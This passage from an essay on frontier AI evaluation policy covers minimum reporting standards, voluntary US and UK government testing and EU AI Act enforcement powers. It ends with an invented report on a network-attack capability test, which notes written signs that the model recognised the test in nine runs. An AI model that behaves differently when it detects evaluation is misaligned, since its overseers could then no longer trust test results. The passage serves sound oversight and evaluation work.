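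The remaining worry is that companies will treat a common minimum as a maximum. A company with strict rules might relax them once its competitors agree to something weaker, and still call itself fully compliant. This could happen, but companies can also weaken their commitments without a common minimum, and Stelling and colleagues found that some already had, without a clear justification. The median score was 18%, so most companies have more room to improve to reach a minimum than to relax their rules to it. The risk is greatest for thresholds, where doing more than the minimum means giving up revenue, and small for reporting, where adding a line to a table takes little effort.

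### What outsiders can check

In the United States, outside testing depends on agreements with the companies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the terms that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI accepted in May 2026. Government evaluators can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. In August, the White House added a framework for testing hacking capabilities, which is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

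These arrangements let the government check a company's claims, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether its testers agreed with the company. The kind of statement STREAM recommends would help even if the full results stayed secret.

Britain's access is also voluntary and has proved fragile. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. By October the institute was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the minister responsible admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume access will last.

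The EU's powers are stronger because they are compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand a provider's documents and test results. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code requires tests to be reproducible, so the Commission can reasonably ask for everything needed to repeat one.

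The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so much of what it learns may stay private. A model that a company never offers in Europe may be outside its authority. The Commission can also more easily check whether a provider followed its own risk tiers than judge whether those tiers were sensible.

### A minimum report for one result

The report below is for an invented model and test. It includes what a second assessor would need to reproduce the result or compare it with another.

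| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model carry out a whole attack on a small network without defenders? |
| Threshold | A true success rate of 10% or more, from version 2 of the company's framework |
| Burden of proof | The company acts unless the test rules out a crossing (rule set before testing) |
| Threat profile | Criminal gang with little skill and existing access to the network |
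| Harm unit | Dollars lost and people injured per incident; no estimate from this test |
| Baselines | Best open-weight model on the test date; no measurement against 2021 tools |
| Model | Exact version and date, and the company that ran it |
| Release condition | Public interface |
| Safeguards during the test | Outer filters off, refusal training on; one refusal, counted as a failure |
| Test | 20-step simulated network, version 1.3; private, with one redacted step published |
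| What the test leaves out | Alarms, security staff, getting into the network in the first place |
| Elicitation | Prompts and tools tuned on a different network; list of all settings tried |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per run; performance still rising at the limit |
| Runs | 40 planned and 40 counted, after two restarts for server faults |
| Scoring | Automatic check of all 20 steps; human review of every full attack for shortcuts |
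| Signs that the model recognised the test | Written signs in nine runs |
| Result | 7 full attacks in 40 runs (17.5%, exact 95% interval 7% to 33%) |
| Comparison | Open-weight model under the same conditions: 2 in 40 (5%, interval 1% to 17%) |
| Result that would have changed the finding | No full attacks in 40 runs |
| Finding | Company treats the threshold as crossed, without proof that it was |
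| Outside check | Government institute read the logs, holds the private details and disputes nothing |
| Timing | Three weeks between the result and the release decision; retest after any major update |

The interval includes 10%, so the company has to act under its precautionary rule. With 40 runs, even one full attack would have put the upper limit at about 13%, so only a result of zero could have kept it below 10%. The new model succeeded more than three times as often as the open-weight one, but by Fisher's exact test, equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time.

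Suppose a second assessor repeats the test and gets 8 full attacks in 40 runs, with an interval from 9% to 36%. That result alone doesn't show a crossing either. Together, the two assessors have 15 full attacks in 80 runs, with a narrower interval of 11% to 29%, which is entirely above the threshold. They can combine their runs only if they used the same model version, safeguards, token budget and scoring rule. If the second assessor had allowed 100 million tokens per run, the higher success rate might have come from the larger budget, and the two results would have to stay separate.
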